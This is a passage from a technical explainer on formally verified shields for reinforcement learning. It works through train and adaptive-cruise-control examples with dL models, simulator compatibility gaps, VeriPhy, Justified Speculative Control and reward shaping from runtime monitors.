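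One-way inclusion preserves safety but little else. The model allows the plant to run for zero seconds, so a simulator in which the train never moves is compatible with it. An agent could practice in that simulator indefinitely without crashing and learn nothing about driving. For the same reason, a proof that the train *can* reach the station doesn't carry over to the simulator.

### The shield as a wrapper

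Feng and colleagues build the shield as a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and the simulator. For a model without unknown quantities, one step of the wrapped simulator looks like this:

```
wrapped_step(s, c):
    m = model_state(s)
    if not monitor(m, model_action(c)):
        c = code_for(fallback(m))
    return simulator_step(s, c)
```

The wrapper translates the state, checks the action, substitutes the fallback if necessary, and then runs the original simulator. The result is another Markov decision process, so any learning algorithm can train in it without modification. To the agent, the shield is part of the environment, so both action codes make the train brake when it is close to the limit.

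The wrapper passes on the original simulator's rewards, but its definition calculates them from the action that the agent proposed. If the reward penalized energy use, an agent would lose reward for an acceleration that the shield had blocked. This issue doesn't arise in Feng and colleagues' train experiments, because their rewards don't penalize braking or accelerating in themselves.

A wrapper can also show the agent which actions are allowed before it chooses one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that does this for grid worlds, small simulated mazes in which the agent moves from square to square. At every step, the software gives the agent a list that marks each action as allowed or forbidden.

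### Why the wrapped train stays safe

Feng and colleagues prove safety for a wider class of models, in which the agent estimates unknown quantities from noisy measurements and has a small budget for estimation errors. When there are no unknown quantities, their proof reduces to an induction over the simulator's steps.

The induction assumes that the first simulator state translates into a model state that satisfies the invariant. This has to be true each time the simulator resets for a new episode. A simulator that picks random starting positions might put the train too close to the limit to stop in time, in which case no shield can keep it from passing the limit.

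Now suppose the current state satisfies the invariant after translation. The next state does too:

1. The code that reaches the simulator stands for a permitted action. Either the monitor accepted the agent's code, or the shield replaced it with the code for the fallback. By Lemma 3.1, the monitor permits the fallback wherever the invariant holds. The round trip through the reverse mapping ensures that the code really stands for the fallback.
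2. Carrying out a permitted action is a run of `Ctrl`, also by Lemma 3.1.
3. Because the environment is compatible, the simulator's transition is a run of `Plant` that begins where the run of `Ctrl` ended.
4. Together they form a run of `Ctrl; Plant` from a state that satisfies the invariant. The safety proof shows that every such run ends in a state that satisfies it again.

The invariant implies `x ≤ e`, so the train is within the limit after every step. This holds for any agent, including an untrained network or a random number generator.

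The result covers only the states that the simulator returns. For the train this makes no difference, because it never rolls backwards, so if it is within the limit at the end of a step, it was within the limit throughout. A robot that has to cross a river by a bridge is harder to check, because it might be on one bank after one step and on the other after the next, and the two states aren't enough to tell whether it used the bridge. The protection then comes from the dL proof, which covers every moment of the plant's run between the two states.

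### Four ways to lose the guarantee

A model-to-simulation gap is any difference between the model and the simulator that can invalidate this argument or mislead the training. For the train, we can calculate the consequences by hand. In each row of the table, the train starts at `x = 0` and 30 m/s, the model has `A = B = 4` and `T = 1`, and the starting state satisfies the invariant.

| What the simulator does | `e` in metres | What the shield allows | Stopping point in the model | Stopping point in the simulator |
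|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds each action for 1.5 seconds | 177 | Accelerating once, then braking | 176.5 | 211.5 |
| Uses Euler integration with one-second steps | 120 | Braking | 112.5 | 128 |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² | 120 | Braking | 112.5 | 150 |
| Accelerates on the code for braking | 120 | "Braking" | 112.5 | None |

**Longer steps.** The monitor permits acceleration because the train would stop at 176.5 metres if it accelerated for one second and then braked fully. In the simulator, the acceleration lasts 1.5 seconds and takes the train to 49.5 metres at 36 m/s. The monitor then blocks further acceleration, but the train needs another 162 metres to brake and stops 34.5 metres past the limit.

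This mistake is easy to make because many training setups repeat each action for several simulation steps to save computing time. Setting `T` to 1.5 fixes it, since the proof holds for every positive `T`. The monitor then calculates 211.5 metres and rejects the action. A simulator that held each action for half a second would have been compatible from the start, though the shield would have been more cautious than necessary.

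**Euler integration.** Explicit Euler integration is the simplest way to simulate a differential equation. It moves the train for a whole step at the speed the train had when the step began. A braking train therefore covers 30 metres in the first second, 26 in the next, and so on:

```
30 + 26 + 22 + 18 + 14 + 10 + 6 + 2 = 128
```

The agent brakes from the first step, which is the only action the shield allows, and still overshoots by 8 metres. Shorter steps reduce the stopping distance, to about 114 metres with steps of a tenth of a second. But for Euler steps of `T` seconds, the stopping distance can be as long as `(v + BT/2)²/(2B)`, which is always more than the model's `v²/(2B)`. One could redo the safety proof with the longer distance, but it would then be a proof about the simulator's motion, which no physical train follows.

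A common variant of Euler's method updates the speed first and then moves the train at the new speed. With one-second steps, braking then takes only 98 metres. This simulator is also incompatible, because the plant has no run that ends there, but its error makes a braking train stop early. So an incompatible simulator isn't necessarily unsafe, but the proof no longer applies to it.

If the brakes are weaker and slow the train at only 3 m/s², it needs 150 metres to stop. If the designer knows this and sets `B` to 3, the starting state with `e = 120` no longer satisfies the invariant, so the designer finds the problem before training begins. But if the braking rate varies between 3 and 4 m/s², no single value of `B` makes the simulator compatible, because the model's plant always brakes at exactly `B`. The designer then needs a model whose plant can brake at any rate of `B` or more. A downhill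 slope also weakens the brakes, by an amount that changes along the track.

**Wrong action codes.** Suppose code 0 makes the simulated train accelerate and code 1 makes it brake, but the action mapping swaps them. If the agent picks 0, the monitor checks "brake" and permits it, and the train accelerates. If the agent picks 1, the monitor checks "accelerate" and rejects it, so the shield substitutes its code for "brake", which is 0. The train accelerates towards the limit in both cases. The action mapping and its reverse still undo each other, so a round-trip check doesn't reveal the error.

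Scaling errors are harder to notice. Learning software often uses actions between −1 and 1, where 1 stands for full acceleration. If the action mapping leaves out the factor of 4, the monitor checks an acceleration of 1 m/s² while the simulator applies 4 m/s². With `e = 160`, the monitor permits the action because it calculates a stopping point of about 150.6 metres, but the train stops at 176.5 metres.

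Prebet and colleagues call such differences the "Model2Sim gap", and they observed crashes caused by one such difference in a third-party highway simulator.

### What one can prove, test or only assume

With only a few action codes, one can check the entire action mapping and also test each code quickly, for example by sending the braking code and seeing whether the speed drops.

The condition on transitions is provable if the simulator has a simple enough update rule. On level track the acceleration is constant during a step, so a simulator doesn't need Euler's method and can use the exact solution:

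| Action | New position | New speed |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | `x + vT + AT²/2` | `v + AT` |
| Brake, if `v ≥ BT` | `x + vT − BT²/2` | `v − BT` |
| Brake, if `v < BT` | `x + v²/(2B)` | `0` |

Each row solves the plant's differential equation, so the proof takes only a few lines of algebra. In the last row, the plant's run ends when the train stops, after `v/B` seconds, because the plant forbids negative speeds, but the simulator's step lasts a full second. The state mapping must therefore set the clock to `v/B`. If it sets the clock to 1, the plant has no matching run, even though the train's position is correct.

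Such a proof is rarely practical for a large physics engine, but one can test the condition by running the model monitor on every transition during training. The Euler simulator fails this test the first time the train accelerates from 30 m/s, because the train moves 30 metres instead of 32. This can happen a kilometre before the limit, when the mismatch is still harmless. But testing covers only the transitions that occur, and a learning agent keeps changing which states it visits.

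Sometimes one can generate the model from the simulator. With a single function call, the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* translates a grid world into the language of PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic models. The software then calculates the risk of every action in every state. The user doesn't have to write or even read the model, and whether it matches the grid world depends only on the generator. But this method has to list every state, which is impossible for the train because its position and speed can take infinitely many values.

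Feng and colleagues don't prove that their simulators are compatible. They used KeYmaera X to prove all 32 proof obligations for their case studies, but these concern the models and the estimation of unknown quantities. They describe the train simulator's track shape, forces and one-second interval between decisions, but not its integration rule. They have published their Python code, so others can check it.

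Their safety theorem therefore applies to their experiments only on the assumption that the simulators are compatible. In the experiments with small error budgets, no shielded agent crashed in runs of up to 400,000 training steps, so any gap was probably small compared with the shield's safety margins. But those margins may have hidden a gap. In one of the train studies, the shield started from a slope limit that Feng and colleagues call very conservative.

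Other kinds of shields also depend on a model of the environment. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair* (2025), which concerns shields derived from temporal logic specifications, describes the fixed environment model as a key limitation of existing methods.

### Real numbers and machine numbers

Lemma 3.1 and the induction both assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.7 comes out slightly below 0.8, so the test `0.1 + 0.7 < 0.8` wrongly returns true. A similar rounding error could make a monitor permit an unsafe action. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors are mathematically correct, but hardly any real processor could evaluate them with infinite precision in a reasonable time.

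Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) solved this problem for monitors with *VeriPhy*, a chain of tools that turns a verified dL model into machine code, with a proof that each step preserves safety. The resulting program wraps an untrusted controller much as Feng and colleagues' wrapper surrounds a simulator. It reads the sensors, gets an action from the controller, checks the action with the controller monitor, and uses a fallback if the check fails.

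VeriPhy stores each quantity as an interval between two 32-bit integers and rounds outwards, so the interval always contains the true value. If a calculation goes beyond the range of 32-bit integers, the corresponding end of the interval becomes infinite. A comparison between intervals can be true, false or unknown.

Suppose the program can only place the train's position between −0.1 and 0.1 metres and its speed between 29.9 and 30.1 m/s. (Rounding alone would give much narrower intervals.) If the train accelerates for a second and then brakes, it stops between 175.4 and 177.6 metres. The monitor's test is then true for `e = 178`, false for `e = 175` and unknown for `e = 177`. VeriPhy treats unknown as false and uses the fallback. Bohrer and colleagues proved that whenever the interval test gives a definite answer, the same test on real numbers gives the same answer. Rounding can therefore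 make the train brake unnecessarily, but it can't make the monitor accept an unsafe action.

The proofs use three theorem provers. KeYmaera X proves that the model and the wrapped controller are safe, Isabelle/HOL handles the interval arithmetic, and HOL4 covers the final program, which is written in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler. To avoid relying on KeYmaera X alone, Bohrer and colleagues also built a verified checker that rechecks its proofs. The safety proofs run to about 200,000 steps, and the checker took 6.5 seconds on the main example.

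VeriPhy also checks the plant while the system runs, whereas Feng and colleagues' wrapper assumes compatibility. Bohrer and colleagues' main example is a small robot that drives towards an obstacle at speed `v` and makes a new decision at least every `ε` seconds. After `t` seconds, its distance to the obstacle should have shrunk by exactly `vt`, but real sensor readings will never match this exactly. VeriPhy therefore uses a looser condition from the safety proof, which requires the remaining distance to be at least `v(ε − t)`, enough to keep driving until the next decision. Suppose the robot starts 50 cm from the obstacle and drives at 25 cm/s with `ε = 0.22`. After 0.2 seconds, the exact equation requires a reading of 45 cm, but the looser condition accepts any reading of at least 0.5 cm.

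The looser check causes fewer false alarms, but it can take longer to detect a wrong model. A similar check for the train, with Euler integration and `e = 120`, would test only whether the stopping point is within the limit. Each braking step pushes the stopping point 2 metres further, so the check fails only after the fourth step, when the stopping point reaches 120.5 metres. By then the train is at 96 metres and needs another 32 metres to stop. When VeriPhy detects a violation of the plant model, it reports it and leaves the response to the user's own recovery code, because no fallback is provably safe once the physical assumptions have failed.

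Bohrer and colleagues tested the program on a robot with a Raspberry Pi computer and a distance sensor that could be off by 3 centimetres. One of the controllers deliberately sped up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. They also generated a program for a train controller, but did not try it on a train. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a summary of this research, the team also tested the generated code in the simulator AirSim.

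The proofs still rely on about 12,000 lines of trusted code at the core of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, some definitions that Bohrer and colleagues translated between the two by hand, and the solvers for real arithmetic. They also rely on the short functions the user writes to read the sensors and operate the motors. These functions do the same job as the state and action mappings. The robot measures distance in micrometres, speed in millimetres per second and time in milliseconds, and a wrong unit in one of these functions would be as dangerous as a wrong mapping in a simulator.

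VeriPhy makes the monitor's arithmetic reliable, but the simulator still rounds its own results. Even a simulator that uses the exact solution for the train will rarely match the plant's result exactly, so strictly speaking it fails the compatibility condition. The error is tiny, though. At a position just under 1,000 metres, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about a ten-trillionth of a metre apart, and neighbouring single-precision numbers about 0.06 millimetres. Over a hundred steps, rounding in single precision might move the train by a few millimetres, whereas Euler integration with one-second steps added 15.5 metres to a single stop.

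## Adaptive cruise control: Q-learning limited by runtime monitors

VeriPhy leaves the user to decide what happens once the physical assumptions have failed. Justified Speculative Control, an earlier method that Fulton and Platzer published in 2018, instead lifts all restrictions on the learning agent's actions. They described it as the first approach to provably safe reinforcement learning and tested it on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a suitable distance from the car in front. Feng and colleagues later built on the method.

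### Car following in relative coordinates

Fulton and Platzer model only the difference between the two cars, which leaves fewer variables for the agent to learn about. Let `r` be the gap between the cars, `v` the speed at which the gap grows, and `a` the relative acceleration. A negative `v` means that the follower is catching up. The model is then:

```
Init  =  A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ r ≥ v²/(2A)
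Ctrl  =  (a := A)
         ∪ (?(r + vT − BT²/2 − (v − BT)²/(2A) ≥ 0); a := −B)
         ∪ (?(v = 0); a := 0)
Plant =  t := 0; {r' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ T}
Safe  =  r ≥ 0
```

The assignment `a := A` makes the gap grow faster or shrink more slowly, so here `A` is the rate at which the follower brakes and `B` the rate at which it accelerates. In the train model, the letters had the opposite meanings. The third option keeps the gap constant and is available only when both cars are moving at the same speed.

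A follower closing in on the leader uses up `v²/(2A)` metres of the gap before braking matches the two speeds. `Init` requires at least that large a gap and also serves as the invariant. The long test checks that the gap would still be large enough after the follower accelerated for `T` seconds.

Suppose the follower can brake at 4 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², and makes one decision per second. It is 20 metres behind the leader and closing at 6 m/s. If it accelerates for a second, the gap shrinks to 13 metres and the closing speed rises to 8 m/s. Braking to match the leader's speed would then take 8 metres, so the controller monitor permits the action. Another second of acceleration would leave a gap of 4 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s, and matching speeds would then take 12.5 metres. The monitor rejects this action, so the follower has to brake.

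The follower's choice alone determines `a`, so the leader drives at a constant speed in the model. If the real leader brakes, the gap shrinks faster than the plant allows.

Two details of the published model need correcting. It never resets the clock with `t := 0`, so all motion would end after `T` seconds in total. Fulton and Platzer also define the gap `r` as the absolute distance between the cars, which is never negative. The safety condition is only meaningful if `r` is the leader's position minus the follower's, which becomes negative when the follower drives through the leader.

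### The algorithm

Justified Speculative Control works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. It uses both kinds of monitor, the model monitor to judge the last transition and the controller monitor to judge the next action:

```
previous = current = start
action = do_nothing
while not done(current):
    if model_monitor(previous, action, current):
        options = [u for u in actions if controller_monitor(current, u)]
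    else:
        options = actions
    action = choose(options)
    previous = current
    current = environment(previous, action)
    learn(previous, action, current)
```

As long as the last transition fits the model, the agent chooses among the permitted actions. If it doesn't, the agent may choose any action, a case Fulton and Platzer call speculation. Their formal definition uses the latest action, but their published listing never updates the stored action, so it would compare every transition with the initial "do nothing".

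The case for speculation is that the envelope's tests come from the plant's equations, so if those equations are wrong, a permitted action may cause a crash and a forbidden one may prevent it. Fulton and Platzer illustrate this in their talk slides with a car that can brake, accelerate or turn, and whose model predicts a safe outcome when the car would actually crash.

Fulton and Platzer chose Q-learning for the experiments, one of the simplest learning algorithms. The agent keeps a table with an estimate, for each pair of state and action, of the discounted reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step, it moves that pair's entry towards the reward it just received plus `γ` times the largest entry for the new state. The table has to be finite, so they discretized the gap and the relative speed.

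### What the theorem guarantees

Fulton and Platzer define a learning process as three sequences: the states `sᵢ`, the actions `uᵢ`, and everything the agent has learned so far, `Lᵢ`, which for Q-learning is the table. `CM` is the controller monitor, `MM` the model monitor and `E` the environment. The process starts in a state that satisfies `Init` and continues as follows:

```
uᵢ       =  choose, using Lᵢ, from the actions u with OK(u, i)
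sᵢ₊₁     =  E(sᵢ, uᵢ)
Lᵢ₊₁     =  update(Lᵢ, sᵢ, uᵢ)

OK(u, i) =  CM(sᵢ, u)  ∨  ¬MM(sᵢ₋₁, uᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)
```

At the first step there is no earlier transition, and `MM` counts as true.

The environment is "accurately modeled" if the following holds for every state `s` and action `u`, where `u(s)` is the state right after the controller has carried out the action:

```
If    Ctrl has a run from s to u(s)
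then  Plant has a run from u(s) to E(s, u)
```

This is an earlier, stricter form of the condition for a compatible environment. It applies to all states, including those outside the invariant. It needs no state or action mapping because the environment already uses the model's variables.

By Theorem 1, if the safety formula is valid, every state in the learning process satisfies `Safe`. The environment must also be accurately modelled, which is clear from the theorem's title and the sentence after the theorem but isn't repeated in the formal statement. In such an environment, the model monitor is always true, so the agent takes only permitted actions. The rest of the argument is the same as for the wrapped train. The theorem also extends to the finished policy if the user provides a fallback known to be safe.

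The argument depends on the model monitor never raising false alarms. With an ordinary shield, a false alarm only makes the car more cautious. In Justified Speculative Control, a false alarm lifts the restrictions on the agent, so it may drive into the car ahead even though the model is correct. Rounding and sensor noise would make an exact model monitor raise false alarms constantly. Prebet and colleagues used a relaxed model monitor in their 2025 highway experiments.

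### After a mismatch

A single transition that doesn't fit the model ends the guarantee, and nothing in the algorithm restores it. Suppose the follower from the earlier example is 41 metres behind the leader and closing at 18 m/s. It needs 40.5 metres to match speeds, so it has to brake. After one second the gap should be 25 metres, but an unmodelled disturbance makes it 23. From then on the follower brakes as hard as it can:

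| Seconds after the disturbance | Gap in metres | Closing speed in m/s | Gap needed in metres | Did the last transition fit the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 14 | 24.5 | No |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 12.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 2.6 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Crash |

The agent can choose freely only at the start. One second later, the car is moving as the model describes, and the agent's choices are restricted again. But the gap is still 1.5 metres too small, and braking leaves that margin unchanged. The controller monitor permits braking because `a := A` has no test, so both monitors are true even though no action in the model can prevent a crash.

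Other monitors would leave the agent with no action at all. In *Safe AI for CPS*, a review of their work published the same year, Fulton and Platzer derive a monitor for a car that must stop before an obstacle. This monitor permits braking only if the car still has room to stop, so outside the invariant it rejects both braking and accelerating. By the formal definition, the learning process ends when the agent has no options left, but a real car keeps moving. The algorithm's listing assumes that the agent always has an option.

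*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) has the same difficulty in a different setting. It calls a state "stuck" if it isn't unsafe but has no safe action. A shielded agent may take any action there, so the safety proof has to assume that the agent never reaches a stuck state.

The model monitor covers the whole control cycle, so it is false if the last action was forbidden, even if the car then moved exactly as the plant describes. An agent that uses its free choice to take a forbidden action therefore gets another free choice at the next step.

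Guarantees can hold despite a mismatch only if the deviations from the model are bounded, as in the obstacle model from *Safe AI for CPS*. Each cycle adds a disturbance of at most `dmax` to the car's acceleration, so the invariant is based on a braking rate of only `B − dmax`. With `B = 4` and `dmax = 1`, a car at 30 m/s has to keep 150 metres free instead of 112.5. The proof holds for any disturbance within the bound, but the car must always leave enough room for the weaker braking.

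*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) states that neither Justified Speculative Control nor comparable methods gave formal guarantees once the modelling assumptions failed, and it lets an agent switch between several verified models. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, a shield with a backup policy meant to steer the system back into the invariant set. With speculation, the agent must find a way back by itself. The shield requires a backup policy and a matching invariant set from the start.

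### Crashes, lost leaders and steady driving

Fulton and Platzer trained agents with and without monitors for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps. They then ran each finished policy from every starting state except those where even full braking would end in a crash. According to the totals in their tables, this left 12,848 starting states. In each run, the follower crashed, braked so often that it lost the leader ("fall behind"), or did neither ("steady").

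They repeated the experiment in a simulator that violates the model by moving the follower 2 units closer to the leader with a probability of 5%. The cells give the number of starting states that led to a crash, to falling behind and to steady driving, in that order:

| Simulator | Training steps | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1,000 | 0 / 12,559 / 289 | 10,644 / 2,162 / 42 |
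| Accurate | 10,000 | 0 / 12,538 / 310 | 10,462 / 2,291 / 95 |
| Accurate | 100,000 | 0 / 12,375 / 473 | 10,492 / 2,284 / 72 |
| With position shifts | 1,000 | 3 / 12,539 / 306 | 10,950 / 1,745 / 153 |
| With position shifts | 10,000 | 7 / 12,502 / 339 | 10,546 / 2,215 / 87 |
| With position shifts | 100,000 | 5 / 12,359 / 484 | 10,561 / 2,242 / 45 |

In the accurate simulator, the monitored agent never crashed during or after training. Theorem 1 predicts this for any agent, even one that picks permitted actions at random, so the absence of crashes confirms that the monitors work but doesn't measure how well the agent learned.

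Fulton and Platzer write that the monitored agent fell behind significantly less often and more often drove steadily, and conclude that learning with monitors is more efficient. Their table supports only the claim about steady driving. After 1,000 steps, the monitored agent fell behind from 12,559 starting states and the unmonitored agent from 2,162. The unmonitored agent mostly crashed before it could fall behind.

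With the monitors, therefore, most of the runs that would have crashed ended with the agent losing the leader instead. After 100,000 steps, the monitored agent drove steadily from 3.7% of the starting states. The unmonitored agent did so from 0.6%, or 3.1% counting only the runs in which it didn't crash. Comparing 3.7% with 3.1% is rough because the two groups of runs start from different states, but it gives little reason to think that the monitors helped the agent learn to follow a car.

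A policy that always brakes satisfies the safety proof, as Fulton and Platzer point out, but it is useless as cruise control. The envelope prevents crashes, but only the reward and the learning algorithm can make the car keep up with the leader, and here they mostly failed. The unmonitored agent is also a weak baseline. A hundred times more training reduced its crashes by only 1.4%, which suggests that this form of Q-learning was poorly suited to the task.

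In the simulator with position shifts, the monitored agent crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states. Fulton and Platzer attribute all of these crashes to the shifts. The agent's caution probably helps explain the low number, since a shift of 2 units does no harm to a car that has already dropped far behind but could cause a crash if the car were following closely.

Fulton and Platzer point out in *Safe AI for CPS* that even rare shifts matter on a long drive. If each control decision has an independent 5% chance of a shift, the chance of at least one shift over a hundred decisions is 99.4%.

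### Rewarding a return to the model

In a final experiment, Fulton and Platzer changed what the agent optimises while it speculates. They turned the model monitor into a number that measures how far the observed state is from what the model predicts, and rewarded the agent for reducing it. In the example above, the model predicted a gap of 25 metres and the sensors measured 23, so the error was 2 metres. They compared the number of starting states that led to a crash:

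| Probability of a shift | Free choice | Reward for returning to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

The slides for Fulton and Platzer's talk give 24 crashes instead of 34 in the last row. Either way, the difference is small compared with the thousands of starting states, and they report only one count per setting, not how much it varies between training runs. It is also unclear how the reward would help in this simulator. If the shifts occur at random, as the description suggests, the agent can't make them less likely.

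A car can also return to the model's physics without returning to the invariant. The braking car in the example matched the model's predictions again within a second, which would have satisfied this reward, but it still crashed. A better target would be the safety margin, which is the gap minus the distance the car needs to match speeds.

### Rewards from the controller monitor

Mitsch's proposal to reward an agent for its safety margin, mentioned earlier for the train, grew out of experiments in Qian and Mitsch's *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Reward shaping adds terms to a reward to guide the agent while it learns. Designers usually write the safety terms by hand, but Qian and Mitsch derived them from the controller monitor of a verified model.

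They convert the monitor's formula into a number piece by piece:

- An inequality `θ ≥ 0` or `θ > 0` becomes the value of `θ`.
- An equation `θ = 0` becomes `−|θ|`, which is zero if the equation holds and negative otherwise.
- "And" becomes the minimum of the two values, and "or" becomes the maximum.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

A true equation always has the value zero, so when it is combined with an inequality, the minimum could never rise above zero and the agent couldn't distinguish 1 metre to spare from 50. Qian and Mitsch therefore ignore an equation that holds and use the value of the remaining conditions. If the equation doesn't hold, its own value counts.

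They prove that a positive result means the monitor is true and a negative result means it is false. Zero is inconclusive if the formula mixes strict and non-strict inequalities. If the formula contains only non-strict inequalities and equations, joined by "and" and "or", zero also means the monitor is true.

The car-following model shows how this works and where it becomes awkward. Without the option of holding the speed, the main part of its monitor is:

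```
a⁺ = A  ∨  (a⁺ = −B  ∧  r + vT − BT²/2 − (v − BT)²/(2A) ≥ 0)
```

With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 6 m/s, accelerating gives the maximum of −6 and 5. The result, 5, is the number of metres to spare after a second of acceleration. With a gap of 13 metres and a closing speed of 8 m/s, accelerating gives the maximum of −6 and −8.5, which is −6. This is the difference in m/s² between the chosen acceleration of −2 and the braking value of 4, not a distance. The car would be 8.5 metres short, but the agent gets the same penalty of 6 for any shortfall of 6 metres or more.

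A monitor combines quantities with different units and importance, so Qian and Mitsch let the designer rescale its overall value or individual parts, as long as the sign stays the same. One of their examples cubes negative values, which turns −6 into −216. But cubing also shrinks small violations, turning −0.5 into −0.125. For speed limits they therefore use the cube root for violations below 1 m/s and the cube for larger ones.

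The simplest way to use the number is to add it to the ordinary reward only when the monitor evaluates to false. If the agent also received it for permitted actions, it would maximize its reward by staying as far as possible from every limit, and might stop making progress.

Another way is potential-based shaping, which rewards the change in safety from one step to the next. If `Φ(s)` is the safety value of a state, the agent gets an extra `γ·Φ(s') − Φ(s)` for moving from `s` to `s'`. This term can speed up learning and is proven not to change which policy is optimal. If the optimal policy under the original reward is unsafe, it therefore stays optimal.

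### Speed limits in LongiControl

Qian and Mitsch tested their rewards in LongiControl, a simulator in which a vehicle should drive as fast as the posted limits allow. The limit is 50 km/h for the first 250 metres, 80 km/h for the next 250, 40 km/h for another 250 and then 50 km/h again. The agent chooses an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s² every tenth of a second.

The formal model is an adapted train protection system, which brakes when the vehicle gets too close to a lower limit. Let `p` be the vehicle's position, `e` the point where it must have slowed to speed `d`, and `ε` the longest time between two decisions. The model requires full braking when:

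```
e − p  ≤  (v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)·(Aε²/2 + vε)
```

A vehicle that approaches the 40 km/h zone at 80 km/h must brake about 66 metres before the sign.

Qian and Mitsch connected this formula to the simulator in two ways. In the first, `d` is the next speed limit, so the vehicle must have slowed down by the time that limit begins. In the second, `d` is the current limit and the vehicle has to meet it only by the end of its zone. They chose this unusual rule to test whether the formal model could influence what the agent learns. The second mapping makes the same formula a much weaker constraint, since a vehicle may enter the 40 km/h zone at 80 km/h and coast for more than 180 metres before the monitor requires it to brake.

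The baseline agent trained with LongiControl's hand-written reward, and the others with rewards derived from the monitor:

| Reward | Mapping | Training epochs until convergence | Safety after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | None | 3,000 | Reference for the others |
| Penalty when the monitor is false | First | 1,250 | Some agents were too fast when the next limit was lower |
| Penalty when the monitor is false | Second | 1,750 | No violation of the monitor |
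| The same penalty, rescaled to emphasise speed | Second | 3,000 | Violated the monitor on entering the 40 km/h zone |
| Potential-based | Second | 2,250 | No violation of the monitor |

Agents converged faster with most of the new rewards, but the baseline agent trained with a learning rate ten times as high, so the reward may not be the only cause. When Qian and Mitsch scored all agents with the hand-written reward, the baseline did best. The others generally left a larger gap between their speed and the limit. The two agents without violations followed the second mapping, so the lack of violations doesn't show that they obeyed the posted limits.

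The rescaled reward changed the agent's behaviour in the intended direction. The agent tended to reach 80 km/h at the end of the 80 km/h zone, as the second mapping encourages, but it overdid this and violated the monitor in the next zone.

These violations are possible because other rewards can outweigh a finite penalty, as with penalties for crashes. If the car-following agent gets 8 points for catching up with the leader and loses 6 for a forbidden acceleration, it still gains 2 points overall. Qian and Mitsch saw brief violations when the penalty was too low.

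They therefore subtracted an extra point for each violation, so that the penalty would exceed anything the agent could gain from the other terms in that step. But the agent maximises the sum of rewards over many steps, and a short violation may lead to higher rewards later. Even if the safest policy has the highest total reward, training may not find it, and a neural network may choose badly in a state it has rarely seen. The proof behind the monitor does not rule out these failures, because it applies only to runs in which every action is permitted.

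Qian and Mitsch recommend adding a dL-based shield to deal with the remaining violations, and cite Justified Speculative Control as an example. Mitsch later described reward shaping and shielding as complementary, because an agent trained with the shaped reward proposes fewer forbidden actions, so the shield intervenes less often.

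## Choosing among several candidate models while learning

A designer who is unsure of the physics will have trouble choosing a single model for the monitor. A model that assumes the weakest plausible brakes forces a car with good brakes to drive far too cautiously, while a proof that assumes good brakes doesn't apply on a wet road. In 2019, Fulton and Platzer proposed model update learning, which gives the agent a finite set of models, each with its own verified controller. The agent takes only actions that all the remaining models permit, and it discards a model when an observation contradicts it.

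### Rewriting a model together with its proof

Every candidate needs a safety proof, and writing each one by hand would take a lot of work. Fulton and Platzer instead use verification-preserving model updates. Each update takes a dL safety formula and its proof script, and returns a new formula with a script that proves it. Most updates change the plant, which is an assumption about the world, and then derive new controller tests from the new plant and the safety condition.

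The simplest update replaces a parameter with a number. Take a car that must stop before an obstacle at `e`, with the same plant and two-way controller as the train. The proof script supplies the invariant and leaves the remaining steps to KeYmaera X's automation. If tests show that the car brakes at 8 m/s², the update substitutes 8 for `B` in both the program and the script. The invariant becomes `x + v²/16 ≤ e`, and the controller becomes:

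```
Ctrl  =  (a := −8)  ∪  (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/16 ≤ e); a := A)
```

Another update adds a disturbance `d` to the acceleration. If `d` lies between `−D` and `D`, with `D` smaller than `B`, the car model becomes:

```
Ctrl  =  (a := −B)  ∪
         (?(x + vT + (A+D)T²/2 + (v + (A+D)T)²/(2(B−D)) ≤ e); a := A)
Dist  =  d := *; ?(−D ≤ d ≤ D)
Plant =  t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a + d, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
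```

Each cycle now runs `Ctrl; Dist; Plant`. The new test assumes the worst case, where the car accelerates at `A + D` and then brakes at only `B − D`. The invariant in the proof script changes in the same way.

A third update makes a stationary obstacle at `(x, y)` move in a circle by adding `x' = −y, y' = x` to the plant. The new controller keeps its distance from the whole circle, and the new proof first establishes that the obstacle stays on it. (The published equations have `y' = −x`, which would send the obstacle along a hyperbola.)

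There is also an update that needs no initial model. It searches exhaustively for linear differential equations that fit recorded data, then derives a controller and a proof that the controller is safe if the equations are correct. However, the data are the only evidence for the equations.

### Discarding models at runtime

Updates take a lot of computation, so engineers would usually apply them before deployment. At runtime, the agent only evaluates the monitors of the resulting models:

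```
models = all_candidates
current = start
action = None
while not done(current):
    if action is not None:
        models = [m for m in models
                  if m.model_monitor(previous, action, current)]
    options = [u for u in actions
               if all(m.controller_monitor(current, u) for m in models)]
    action = choose(options)
    previous = current
    current = environment(previous, action)
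    learn(previous, action, current)
```

Suppose there are two candidates for the car, one with `B = 8` for a dry road and one with `B = 4` for a wet road. Both have `A = 2` and `T = 1`. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 52 metres from the obstacle:

| | Strong brakes, `B = 8` | Weak brakes, `B = 4` |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed if the car brakes now | 25 m | 50 m |
| Distance needed if it first accelerates for a second | 51.25 m | 81.5 m |
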